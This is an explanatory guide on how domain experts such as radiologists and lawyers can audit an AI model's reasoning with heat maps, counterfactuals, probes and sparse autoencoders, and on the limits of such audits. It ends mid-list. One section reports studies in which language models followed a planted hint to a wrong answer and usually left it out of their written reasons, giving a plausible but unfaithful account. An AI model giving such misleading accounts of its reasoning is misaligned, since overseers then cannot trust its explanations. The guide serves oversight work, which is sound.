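# How domain experts can audit an AI model's reasoning with interpretability tools, and where such inspection fails

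## What it means to audit a model's reasoning

An audit of an AI model's reasoning examines the grounds on which the model reaches its outputs, rather than how often those outputs are right. Interpretability tools provide evidence by tracing an output back to parts of the input or to numbers inside the network. Domain experts use this evidence to judge the model's reasoning. They are professionals in the field where the model will be used, such as physicians or lawyers, and are not machine-learning specialists. A physician knows, for example, that a shadow at the base of a lung bears on pneumonia and that the make of the scanner does not. But the tools' results are expressed as pixels, word fragments, scores and numbered components, so somebody has to translate them into a statement that the expert can judge sound or unsound.

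When a model scores a patient's risk of death from 46 recorded items, auditing its reasoning means finding out what the score depends on and whether it should depend on those things. "Reasoning" is a loose word here, because the model does not deliberate.

### The asthma rule

The standard example comes from a large project in the mid-1990s that compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. (AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)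 A less accurate method produced if-then rules that a person could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

This pattern is medically backwards, but it was in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) added in a later talk that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. The inputs covered history, examination, laboratory results and X-ray findings but not the treatment that followed, so a learning method could only attribute their lower death rate to asthma. A hospital that used such a model to decide on admission would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept earlier asthmatic patients alive.

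Accuracy figures could not reveal this, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients. The asthmatics in the test set had also gone to intensive care, so scoring them as low risk was correct and raised the model's AUC. Caruana (2022) makes this point in his slides, and adds that the same model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

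The project went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could find the weight for asthma and change its sign. They inferred that the neural network must have learned the pattern because the cruder method had, but nobody ever read the rule out of the network itself. They knew ways to retrain a network to correct for asthma, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

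That worry proved justified. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a few for pairs of inputs, to the records of 14,199 patients. The asthma effect reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. According to a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s team had missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease because the rule-based system happened to learn no rules about them. The readable model was no less accurate than random forests, a method whose models people cannot easily read (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846). Its 46 named inputs fit on one scrollable page, but the pixels of an X-ray or the words of a contract would not, and most models that handle them are of a kind that nobody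 can simply read.

### The answer, the written reasons and the computation

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. One X-ray shows a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and the drain a surgeon has already inserted to let the air out. When asked whether there is a pneumothorax, the model answers yes and writes that a thin line marks the edge of the lung at the top right, with no lung markings beyond it.

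An auditor can inspect the answer, which is correct, and the written reason, which is much like what a radiologist would have written. Neither shows whether the computation, the arithmetic that turned pixels into "yes", used the edge of the lung or the drain. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, lists pneumothorax models that relied on chest drains among its examples of shortcuts, which are signals that predict the right answer in the training data but are not sound grounds for it. Relying on drains is a problem because doctors insert them after diagnosing a pneumothorax, so the patients who most need the model do not have one.

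Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, propose a formal check of whether a model reaches the right diagnosis on the right grounds. The check uses critical symptoms, which are findings that are enough on their own for a clinician to make a diagnosis. When a patient has such a symptom, a model can fail by missing the diagnosis, or by giving the right diagnosis when the patient's other data alone would have guaranteed the same output. Accuracy detects only the missed diagnosis, but Sonna and Grastien treat the two as separate faults with separate remedies.

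The corresponding distinction for explanations is between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person, and faithfulness, which is how well it matches what actually drives the model's output. If the drain produced the "yes", the sentence about the edge of the lung is plausible but unfaithful, because it is good radiology but doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. An explanation that the patient has a drain and that people with drains usually have a pneumothorax would have been implausible but faithful, and much more useful to the hospital. A radiologist can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but judging faithfulness requires comparing it with the model itself, because a plausible explanation looks the same whether or not it is faithful.

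### Why written reasons are not enough

Language models readily write out reasons, often as a series of steps before the answer (a "chain of thought"), but these steps may not match the computation that produced the answer. Some developers encourage readers to treat the two as the same. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) presents a model whose written traces "reveal why a conclusion was reached", and reports a reader study in which the traces raised radiologists' confidence, helped them audit errors and shortened the time to a final report. Well-written traces with no connection to the computation could also raise confidence and save time, so the study does not show whether the traces reflect how the model reached its conclusions.

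*MIRAGE* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that a trace can be fluent and appear to be based on an image when the model has received none. On a chest radiology benchmark, a small text-only model trained on questions and answers without the images beat the leading image-reading systems and human radiologists. *MIRROR* (2026) describes machine-written radiology prose as hard to audit "precisely because it reads well". The system it presents gives its language component only the findings of a separate image classifier, not the image itself. This keeps the language component from adding invented findings to the report, but the basis for the classifier's findings remains as obscure as before.

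Direct tests of written medical reasoning are recent. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to three commercial models from 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each model had to answer in at most five reasoning steps and quote the part of the question that each step relied on. The researchers then hid one quoted passage at a time and asked again. If the answer depended on a step, hiding the passage behind that step should have changed the answer. The answer changed for about 10% of the steps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of grading methods, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the field and this study the closest existing approach to filling it.

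It is easy to read too much into the 10%, because examination cases contain redundant evidence. One of the questions describes a baby with silver hair, repeated infections and white blood cells full of large vacuoles, and a physician who could not see one of those findings might well keep the same diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues call the result a lower bound, since hiding one quotation at a time misses steps that matter only in combination. They also found that redaction corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong, which they interpret as a sign of after-the-fact rationalisation. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and for two of the three models the difference could be due to chance.

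Their test with planted hints is harder to dismiss, because the researchers supplied the main cause of the wrong answers themselves. They added a line to the prompt that named a wrong option as the correct one. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. When a model didn't mention the hint, a reader would have found a medical argument for an answer that mostly came from the hint.

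Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar deletion test on six other models and 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time, and less often for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). Easy questions with many clues could alone produce that difference. The method is also rougher. In its worked example, the paper counts deleting DiGeorge syndrome as having changed the answer, although the case as printed never mentions the syndrome.

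In legal work, a model may cite an authority that had no effect on its verdict. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of a case fixed and swapped the legal authority that the model had to apply. In the human-rights cases, for example, a model judged the same facts under Article 8 of the European Convention (private and family life) and then under Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment). The seven models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their written reasons, but their verdicts changed with the authority far less reliably. Verdicts changed in 30.0% to 76.7% of the human-rights and US Supreme Court cases, and in 43.3% to 50.0% of cases about non-disclosure agreements, where the swapped authority was a contractual obligation.

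An unchanged verdict can be correct, since one set of facts can breach both articles or neither. The fairest figures come from cases where the correct answers differ, so a model must change its verdict to get both right. The non-disclosure agreements included twelve such cases per model, and the verdict changed in 50.0% to 66.7% of them. Twelve is a very small sample, and a model could also have kept its verdict because it misread one of the obligations. The prompt also told the models to name an authority, which partly explains why they did so at a high rate. Still, a lawyer who took the citation as proof that the verdict depended on it would often have been wrong.

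Models trained to reason at length before they answer are somewhat more faithful in their written reasoning, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that they are still not entirely faithful, even on ordinary prompts with no planted bias. For an auditor, a written reason is best treated as a hypothesis about the model's computation. It is easy to obtain and written in the expert's own language, but it needs to be tested against independent evidence.

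### What the expert may receive instead

The hospital's technical staff could give the radiologist several further kinds of evidence about the film with the drain. The most common is attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to this output. Software usually draws the scores as colours over the film, producing a heat map (also called a saliency map). The brightest patch here might lie on the drain. If the input were a contract, the software would shade its words in the same way.

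A counterfactual is a version of the case altered so that the model gives a different output. For example, the staff might erase the drain from the film and leave the lung unchanged. If the answer changes to "no pneumothorax", it depended on the drain. Erasing the drain is an intervention, a change to the input or to a number inside the network that tests whether the output depends on what was changed.

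The remaining tools look at activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes the film. A probe is a simple classifier that engineers train to read a concept, such as "chest drain present", from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about the drain, though the model may not use it to produce its answer. A probe requires someone to think of the concept first. To look for unsuspected concepts, engineers can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature is a learned direction in the activations. It has a number and often a feature label, a short description of what seems to make it active. The radiologist might see that feature 20417, "tubes and lines", is strongly active. An attribution graph is a diagram of the estimated influences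 from the input through features to the output, for one prompt. It might show a thick arrow from the drain to feature 20417 and on to "yes", and a thin one from the edge of the lung.

The outputs of interpretability tools, like a model's written reasons, can be plausible without being faithful. A heat map may highlight the edge of the lung when the model's answer depends on the chest drain. Tools also produce conflicting outputs. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns radiologists against picking the output that fits their clinical intuition, because that builds their expectations into the audit.

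### Auditing a model and checking a case

A radiologist may use the same heat map for two different tasks. Before the hospital adopts the model, the radiologist tries to find out what it relies on across the patients it will be used for. The radiologist has time to look at many films, engineers can edit them and run the model again, and the hospital can still refuse the product or demand changes. Once the model is in use, the radiologist has to decide whether to believe a particular output for a particular patient. The radiologist then has perhaps a minute and one explanation, but also the film itself and the patient's history.

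The same observation carries different weight in an audit of one prediction than in an audit of the model. *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024) cites an audit in which heat maps showed that markers on chest X-rays, such as the letters for the left and right side, were driving predictions. On a single film, a highlighted letter could be an accident of the method. When it recurs over many films, it is a finding about the model, and developers can respond by removing the markers. Similarly, a physician who saw "low risk" beside an asthmatic's name could have overruled the score for that patient, but the asthma rule would still have applied to the next one.

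Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that explanation methods fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They preferred rigorous validation, both at the hospital where a model was developed and elsewhere, and cautioned against requiring explainability. In a talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor systems, but warned that advice that seems transparent can cause overconfidence. Validation alone can miss flaws like the pneumonia model's, because the model would also have appeared accurate at any other hospital that rushed its asthmatics to intensive care.

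Checks on single cases can contribute to an audit if someone at the hospital collects the findings and passes them to the developer. For example, a radiologist who sees the drain highlighted on film after film has evidence about the model that no individual report contains.

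## Preparing the audit: the question, the people and the access

### Turning a worry into a question

People who want a model audited usually start with a worry too vague to test. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (XAI means explainable AI), Mansi and Riedl (2025) collected useful examples by interviewing ten physicians about an imaginary system that recommends drug doses. The physicians feared that the training data would not reflect their own patients or region, that recommendations would lag behind new treatment guidelines, and that data-entry errors in the medical record would carry through to the output. They doubted that the data could capture what a doctor learns at the bedside. They also worried that they and their colleagues would default to the system's answer in a busy hospital.

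Only some of these worries concern the model's reasoning. Whether a hurried colleague accepts the output depends on the ward. A model cannot use bedside findings it never receives, and the list of inputs quickly shows whether it receives them. Checking whether the training patients resemble local ones requires the developer's documentation and a trial on local records. The worry about data-entry errors does concern what the output depends on, and an auditor can easily test it by changing a patient's weight from 70 kg to 700 kg and seeing whether the recommended dose rises too.

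A testable question specifies the thing the model might rely on, the output, the group of cases, and the result that would count as a yes. "Does the model use the chest drain?" leaves out the cases and the result. A better question is "Does erasing the drain change the model's answer from yes to no in more than one in twenty X-rays that show both a pneumothorax and a drain?" The one-in-twenty limit is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, so the radiologist should set it before anyone runs the model.

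### Writing down the grounds in advance

Before seeing any heat map or other output, the expert lists the features a sound judgement of these cases would rely on and those it must not rely on. For pneumothorax, the first list includes the edge of the lung and the missing lung markings beyond it. The second includes the drain, the letters that mark left and right, and anything that identifies the hospital or the machine. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes past failures that suggest more items for the second list. Pneumonia and COVID-19 models relied on signs of portable imaging or of a particular institution, and mammography models learned the image characteristics of one manufacturer's equipment. The expert can find others by asking who put each thing on the film or in the record and whether that person already knew the diagnosis, as with the drain.

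The lists need to state the direction of each factor's effect as well as the factor itself. A pneumonia risk score should consider asthma, so a list that said only "asthma" would not have exposed the model's rule that asthma lowers the risk. The entry has to say that asthma raises it. A lawyer preparing to audit a contract-review model would do the same with clauses, noting for example that a broad exception for public information weakens a confidentiality obligation, and would put the parties' names on the second list. Items the expert is undecided about go on a separate list, so that nobody can later claim to have always thought them sound.

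The order matters because someone who sees a bright patch first can usually think of a reason for it. Wang and colleagues describe Schuhmacher and colleagues' earlier framework, which requires an explanation to be a falsifiable hypothesis connected to the physical sample behind the image. Dated lists make the audit falsifiable in this sense because they record in advance which findings would count against the model. It helps if two experts write the lists separately. If they disagree about what a sound judgement rests on, finding out now wastes less work than finding out after they have reviewed sixty cases.

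### Choosing the tool

Auditors should choose a tool to suit their question. Often they do the reverse, because a product comes with a heat map and they ask whatever a heat map can help them answer. Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about interpretability research in medical imaging, arguing that work that starts from existing methods tends to address only what is currently feasible instead of what people need.

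*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* matches explanation methods to clinical questions. Its recommendations include LIME and SHAP, two methods that experts will often see named. LIME hides patches of an image in many combinations and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output, so it suits single cases. SHAP gives each input a "fair share" of the prediction, and engineers can combine its scores over many patients to see which inputs matter across a group. The table below matches tools that read a network's internal numbers to questions in the same way.

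| Question | Tool | What the tool cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of this film or text influenced the output? | Heat map or shaded text | What it was about that part that mattered |
| Which inputs matter most across a group of patients? | Attribution scores combined over many cases | Whether relying on those inputs is medically sound |
| Would the answer change if this one thing were different? | Edited case or counterfactual | Reliance on anything that nobody thought to edit |
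| Does the network hold information about a concept I can name? | Probe | Whether the output depends on that information |
| Is the network responding to something nobody has named? | Sparse autoencoder | Whether its list of features is complete, or its labels right |
| By what route did this one output arise? | Attribution graph | Whether other prompts take the same route |
| How far should I rely on this prediction? | Uncertainty estimate | Why the model made the prediction |

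Most audits need methods from at least two rows of this table. Heat maps of many films may suggest that the model relies on the drain, and edited films can then test whether it does. The team should agree beforehand what it will do if two tools conflict. According to the review, small differences are to be expected because methods define importance differently. A large difference needs further work, for example when one method highlights a mass in the lung and another highlights the margin of the image. The review advises radiologists to consult quantitative validation data, raise the discrepancy with the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and meanwhile rely on their own clinical judgement rather than defer to either output. The audit can also record the disagreement as unresolved.

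### How many cases to review

Ten cases feel like a lot to someone who has just read ten films closely, but they establish very little. Suppose that a fault affects a fraction *p* of all cases, and that the expert reviews *n* cases chosen at random. The chance of seeing no fault at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

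For ten clean cases the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so a model that reasons badly about one patient in four could still pass such a review. For 60 clean cases the bound is about 5%, roughly the level needed for the question about erasing drains. The bound is approximately 3 divided by *n*, the number of clean cases, so showing that a fault affects fewer than 1% of cases takes about 300 clean ones.

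The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the reviewer recognises every fault, and either assumption may be wrong. If reviewers notice only half of the faults, 60 clean reviews are compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. The engineer can estimate what share of faults reviewers miss by planting known ones, for example by training a copy of the model to rely on a marker in the corner of the film and mixing its explanations with the others.

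A random sample can also miss a fault confined to a small group. If one patient in ten has asthma, 60 random cases will include about six asthmatics, and six clean cases leave an upper bound of 39% on the fault rate for that group. An auditor concerned about asthmatics therefore has to draw a separate sample of them. It is also worth examining cases that the model got wrong or was close to undecided on, because they may show faults that a random sample misses. The team should keep these cases apart from the random sample because they cannot be used to estimate how common a fault is.

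### Blinding the reviewers and measuring agreement

A reviewer who knows that the model's answer was right is likely to judge its reasoning more leniently. Whoever prepares the cases should therefore withhold the confirmed diagnosis and, if the audit compares several products, their names. This blinds reviewers only partly, since a radiologist can often judge the answer from the image. The preparer should also mix in control explanations that don't depend on what the model learned, such as heat maps from a copy of the model whose learned parameters the engineer has scrambled. If reviewers rate these as highly as the real explanations, their ratings are not evidence about the model.

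At least two experts should review the same cases independently, so that the team can measure how far they agree. The raw percentage flatters them when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two reviewers, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer gives each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

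Suppose two radiologists judge 60 explanations. Both call 51 sound and 3 unsound, and each rejects 3 more that the other accepts. They agree on 54 of 60, or 90%. But each says "sound" 90% of the time, so they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), about 0.44. The audit is meant to find unsound explanations, and the radiologists agree on only 3 of the 9 that at least one of them rejected.

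A low kappa in a trial round often means that the written lists are ambiguous, and the experts can clarify them before the main sample. If kappa stays low after that, members of the profession may disagree about what counts as a sound reason here, and the audit should report both sets of verdicts.

Published studies rarely measure explanation quality this carefully. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a systematic review of diagnostic studies from January 2016 to January 2021. The review counted 490 radiology studies that used deep learning, of which 179 included an explanation method and one used a formal measure of explanation quality. Practice may have improved since then, but a hospital is unlikely to find such a measure in a vendor's brochure.

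### What the expert needs to know, and what the engineer supplies

A domain expert can audit a model without writing code, but needs to know what the attribution scores are measured against. Many attribution methods compare an input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for "nothing there". On a chest X-ray, the widely used Integrated Gradients method scores each pixel so that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the X-ray and its output for the baseline. If the engineer chose a plain black image as the baseline, any black pixel in the X-ray scores zero, however the model uses it. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so the trapped air of a pneumothorax can score close to zero, and a radiologist who hadn't asked about the baseline might conclude that the model ignores it.

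Controls need the same attention. The review describes work in which Adebayo and colleagues scrambled models' learned parameters step by step and found that several popular methods still produced similar heat maps. A sensible-looking map is therefore informative only if the scrambled model's map looks different, so the expert should ask to see the two side by side.

Physicians already understand base rates from screening tests, and the same arithmetic applies to an audit. Suppose a tool flags 90% of unsound outputs and 10% of sound ones, and 2% of outputs are unsound. In 1,000 outputs it will flag 18 unsound ones and 98 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in six is correct.

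The expert also has to know how scores can mislead. An output of "82% likelihood of malignancy" indicates the model's confidence in that answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. A high attribution score for smoking means that the smoking entry raised this output, but it doesn't show how smoking affects the patient. A strongly active feature may have little effect on the answer.

The engineer supplies the exact version of the model that the hospital will use, draws the random sample, edits the cases, runs the controls and records every setting. The engineer also needs to show the expert the images as the model receives them, a step that is easy to forget. Software typically resizes films and adjusts their brightness before the network processes them, and the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung may disappear when the image is shrunk. If the expert cannot see the line in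 the reduced image either, that is itself a finding. The engineer must also explain what a tool's output is evidence for, but only the expert judges whether a reason is medically or legally sound. Ideally, a third person keeps the key that shows which explanations were controls.

The team should also address worries about legal exposure before anyone writes down a verdict. Mansi and Riedl conclude that physicians need to know how documentation and auditing requests might become part of a legal case. A radiologist who thinks an audit note could turn up in a malpractice suit may write a vaguer one.

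The case for training clinicians in this rests more on argument than on trials. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* calls effective oversight of AI tools a core competency for radiologists, because they use the tools, help decide whether to buy them and can tell developers when a model relies on something anatomically implausible. However, it reports no test of whether a course improves their oversight. Legal requirements have loosened. The EU's AI Act originally required providers (those who develop a system or sell it under their own name) and deployers (the organisations that use it) to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, in law firms as much as in hospitals. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act, and its preamble explains that providers and deployers should now only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, because the stricter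 duty burdened smaller companies in particular. An audit team can partly make up for the lack of evidence by planting faults and measuring how well its own reviewers find them after whatever training they have had.

### What access each tool requires

With query access, an auditor can submit cases and receive outputs. That is enough to test edited cases and to use LIME and SHAP, which only require measuring how the output changes when inputs are altered. It was also enough for the tests of written medical reasoning that hid one quoted passage at a time. Numerical scores are much more useful than labels alone, since erasing a drain might lower a score from 0.95 to 0.55 and leave the label at "pneumothorax". The number of queries allowed also matters, because a method that hides patches in many combinations may need hundreds of runs for a single film.

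Many heat maps need more than this. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods in radiology, uses gradients, which measure how much the score for the predicted class would change if a number in one of the network's last layers changed slightly. Probes and sparse autoencoders need the activations for many cases. The engineer generally needs the full weights, meaning all the numbers the network learned in training, to scramble the parameters for a control, alter an activation mid-computation or build an attribution graph. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but interpreting them takes a long time. Access to the training data is a separate request and often a valuable one. With it, the radiologist could count how many pneumothorax films in the training set show a drain and judge how often the shortcut would have worked in training.

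Vendors control most of this, and some device makers have withheld their models from outside auditors. A vendor may offer to run the analysis itself, which can be acceptable if the hospital chooses the cases, withholds the confirmed diagnoses from the vendor and specifies the controls. A heat map built into the product is weaker evidence because the hospital cannot check how the vendor made it. According to the review, two products can both advertise explanations even though there is no meaningful way to compare their quality.

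### What the law gives professionals

In the EU, the AI Act will entitle a hospital or law firm to information about high-risk systems, but not to the model itself. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13* requires such a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect that accuracy. The items most useful to an auditor are required only conditionally: performance figures for particular groups of patients and details of the training data "when appropriate", and information that helps to explain or interpret the output "where applicable". The article does not mention weights, activations or query access for testing.

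The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to deliver the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) analyse this unusual mention of a psychological bias in legislation and describe the duty as enabling awareness. A provider could presumably satisfy it with a warning and some training material, even if overseers still rely on the output as much as before.

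According to the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, the right to an explanation belongs to a person whom a decision significantly affects, not to the expert auditing the system. That person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, but not medical devices. A lawyer could therefore invoke it for a client whom an employer had rejected with the help of such a system, but a radiologist could not use it to question a vendor.

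Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union has postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The postponement does not explicitly cover the chapter that contains Article 86, but the right in that article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are postponed. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

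Under the amended AI Act, a regulator, the EU's AI Office, may order operators of the systems it supervises to provide access to those systems and explain them. It may also appoint independent outside experts and auditors. A physician or lawyer appointed this way could see far more than one who works for a customer.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which clinical software to regulate partly by its transparency. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA guidance issued in January, explains four criteria that software must meet to fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. One is that the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language the general method, the data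 behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary.

The guidance is of limited help to an auditor. It is not binding, and it describes documentation from which a clinician can learn how a developer built and tested the software, but not whether a particular output depended on a drain. It also excludes software that analyses medical images, which remains a device however transparent it is. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the review criterion, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review anything. The 2026 version dropped most of its language on urgent decisions from another criterion, as the National Law Review reports, but added new wording on them to this one. For devices, the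 FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding joint principles in June 2024, under which makers should communicate performance, limitations and data characteristics, and information about the model "where appropriate".

A hospital that wants more than documentation therefore has to secure it by contract, and has the best chance of doing so before it buys. The contract can grant query access to the deployed version, including numerical scores and enough queries for the planned sample. It can also require notice of every update, since an audit of one version may not hold for the next.

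## Reading highlighted text and heat maps

Attribution is usually the first output an expert sees, because engineers can produce it for almost any model and it looks familiar. Shaded words look like a colleague's highlighting, and a coloured patch on an X-ray looks like a radiologist's outline of an abnormality. But the colours show the results of a calculation, and an expert who knows roughly how that calculation works can avoid several misreadings.

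### How the scores are calculated

Occlusion is the easiest method to follow. The engineer runs the model on the whole case and records its score, then covers one part of the input, such as a sentence or a small square of the film, and runs the model again. The fall in the score is the attribution for that part. The engineer repeats this for each part, covering only one at a time. A film of 320 by 320 pixels, covered 16 by 16 pixels at a time, needs 400 extra runs. The grey square used to cover part of a film is unlike anything in the training films, so the score may fall because of the square rather than what it hides.

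Occlusion handles duplicated evidence badly. For example, a model might predict whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation in a case about delayed proceedings. Its score is 1 if the text states either that the proceedings took nine years or that a national court admitted the delay, and 0 if it states neither. If the text states both, hiding one leaves the score at 1, so each fact gets an attribution of zero, although together they account for the whole score.

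The gradient is also zero here, because the score has already reached its maximum and a slight change in either fact leaves it there. Integrated gradients avoids this by measuring the gradient all the way from the baseline to the actual case. The formula, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) give it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, is, for one number *xᵢ* in the input:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x̄ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [∂*S*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*)) / ∂*xᵢ*] dα

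Here *x* is the input, *x̄* is the baseline, *S* is the model's score, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the actual input). In practice the engineer:

1. chooses a baseline, such as a black image or a blank text;
2. blends the baseline into the real input in small steps, perhaps fifty of them;
3. computes the gradient for every number in the input at each step;
4. averages those gradients and multiplies each average by the difference between the input and the baseline.

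In the example, each fact counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and the score is the sum of the two, capped at 1. As the facts fade in together, the score rises until both reach 0.5, then stays at 1. The gradient for each fact is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each fact receives an attribution of 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, the full difference between the score for the case and the score for a blank text. The split is even because both facts fade in at the same rate, so a lawyer shouldn't conclude from it that they carry equal legal weight.

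Text needs one more step because words are not numbers. The software splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model represents each token as a list of several hundred numbers. The engineer computes an attribution for every number in the list, then adds the attributions to get one score per token. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (Belew, 2025) applied this method to three language models trained on legal text and one general model, colouring positive scores green and negative scores red.

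Belew's examples show two ways to misread the shading. One model split the surname Gaskill into "gas" and "kill", and a lawyer who saw "kill" shaded might look for a violent crime in a case that has none. Most of the differences between the models came from how they split text. The colours can also change meaning. When the models had to decide whether a sentence overruled earlier law, the example of a correct answer was mostly green and the example of a wrong one mostly red. When they had to pick the right legal holding out of five, correct answers generally had negative totals and wrong answers positive ones. Belew attributes the sign to the answer label used in the calculation. An expert therefore needs to know which output a green word supports.

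Totals are also hard to compare between models. On the five-way task, the average total ranged from −3.53 for the general model to −0.05 for one of the legal models, even though all four models had similar average confidence, between 0.70 and 0.76.

### Scoring highlights for faithfulness

If the highlighted passages drive the output, the model should give nearly the same output when it receives only those passages (sufficiency), and its confidence should fall when it receives everything except them (comprehensiveness). *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) measures both properties on a scale that corrects for the model's output on a blank text.

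Write *p* for the probability the model gives to its own prediction. Then:

Sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(full text) − *p*(highlights alone))

Comprehensiveness = max(0, *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the highlights))

Normalized sufficiency = (sufficiency − *S*₀) / (1 − *S*₀)

Normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / (1 − *S*₀)

*S*₀ is the sufficiency of a blank text. Suppose a model gives a violation a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.84 on the highlights alone, 0.55 with the highlights removed and 0.40 on a blank text. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.84) = 0.94, and *S*₀ is 1 − (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.50. Normalized sufficiency is (0.94 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.88, and normalized comprehensiveness is (0.90 − 0.55) / 0.50 = 0.70. The full text raises the probability by 0.50 over a blank text. The highlights alone recover 88% of this rise, and removing them loses 70% of it.

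These figures need a comparison, because longer highlights have an advantage and even random ones score well above zero. A method that highlighted the entire document would score 1 on both measures. In the study by Namazov and colleagues, random highlights had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.45, which makes the 0.70 in the example less impressive. Neither measure tests whether a lawyer could make sense of the highlighted passages.

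### Ten human-rights cases

Namazov and colleagues put that last question to lawyers, using a model that predicts violations of the European Convention on Human Rights. They first had to correct the data. A widely used dataset from 2019 labelled 5,263 cases as "no violation", but the Court had reached that conclusion in only 1,143 of them. In most of the others, the Court had rejected the application as inadmissible without examining its merits, for example because it came too late. In some, the Court had found a violation, but the wording of its conclusion did not match the keywords used for labelling.

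For their new dataset the researchers collected about 390,000 cases from the Court's public database, up to December 2025. They kept the 89,000 that were in English and had usable records, and filtered these by criteria that a legal expert had specified. This left 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. They trained a small legal language model, LEGAL-BERT, on a balanced subset with 1,573 of each. It reached an F1 score of 0.77. (F1 combines how many of the model's positive calls are right with how many of the true positives it finds; 1 is perfect.)

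The study compared two methods of extracting rationales:

- ISR runs several attribution methods on a case, including LIME and integrated gradients, and tries highlights of different lengths. It keeps the combination whose removal changes the model's output most.
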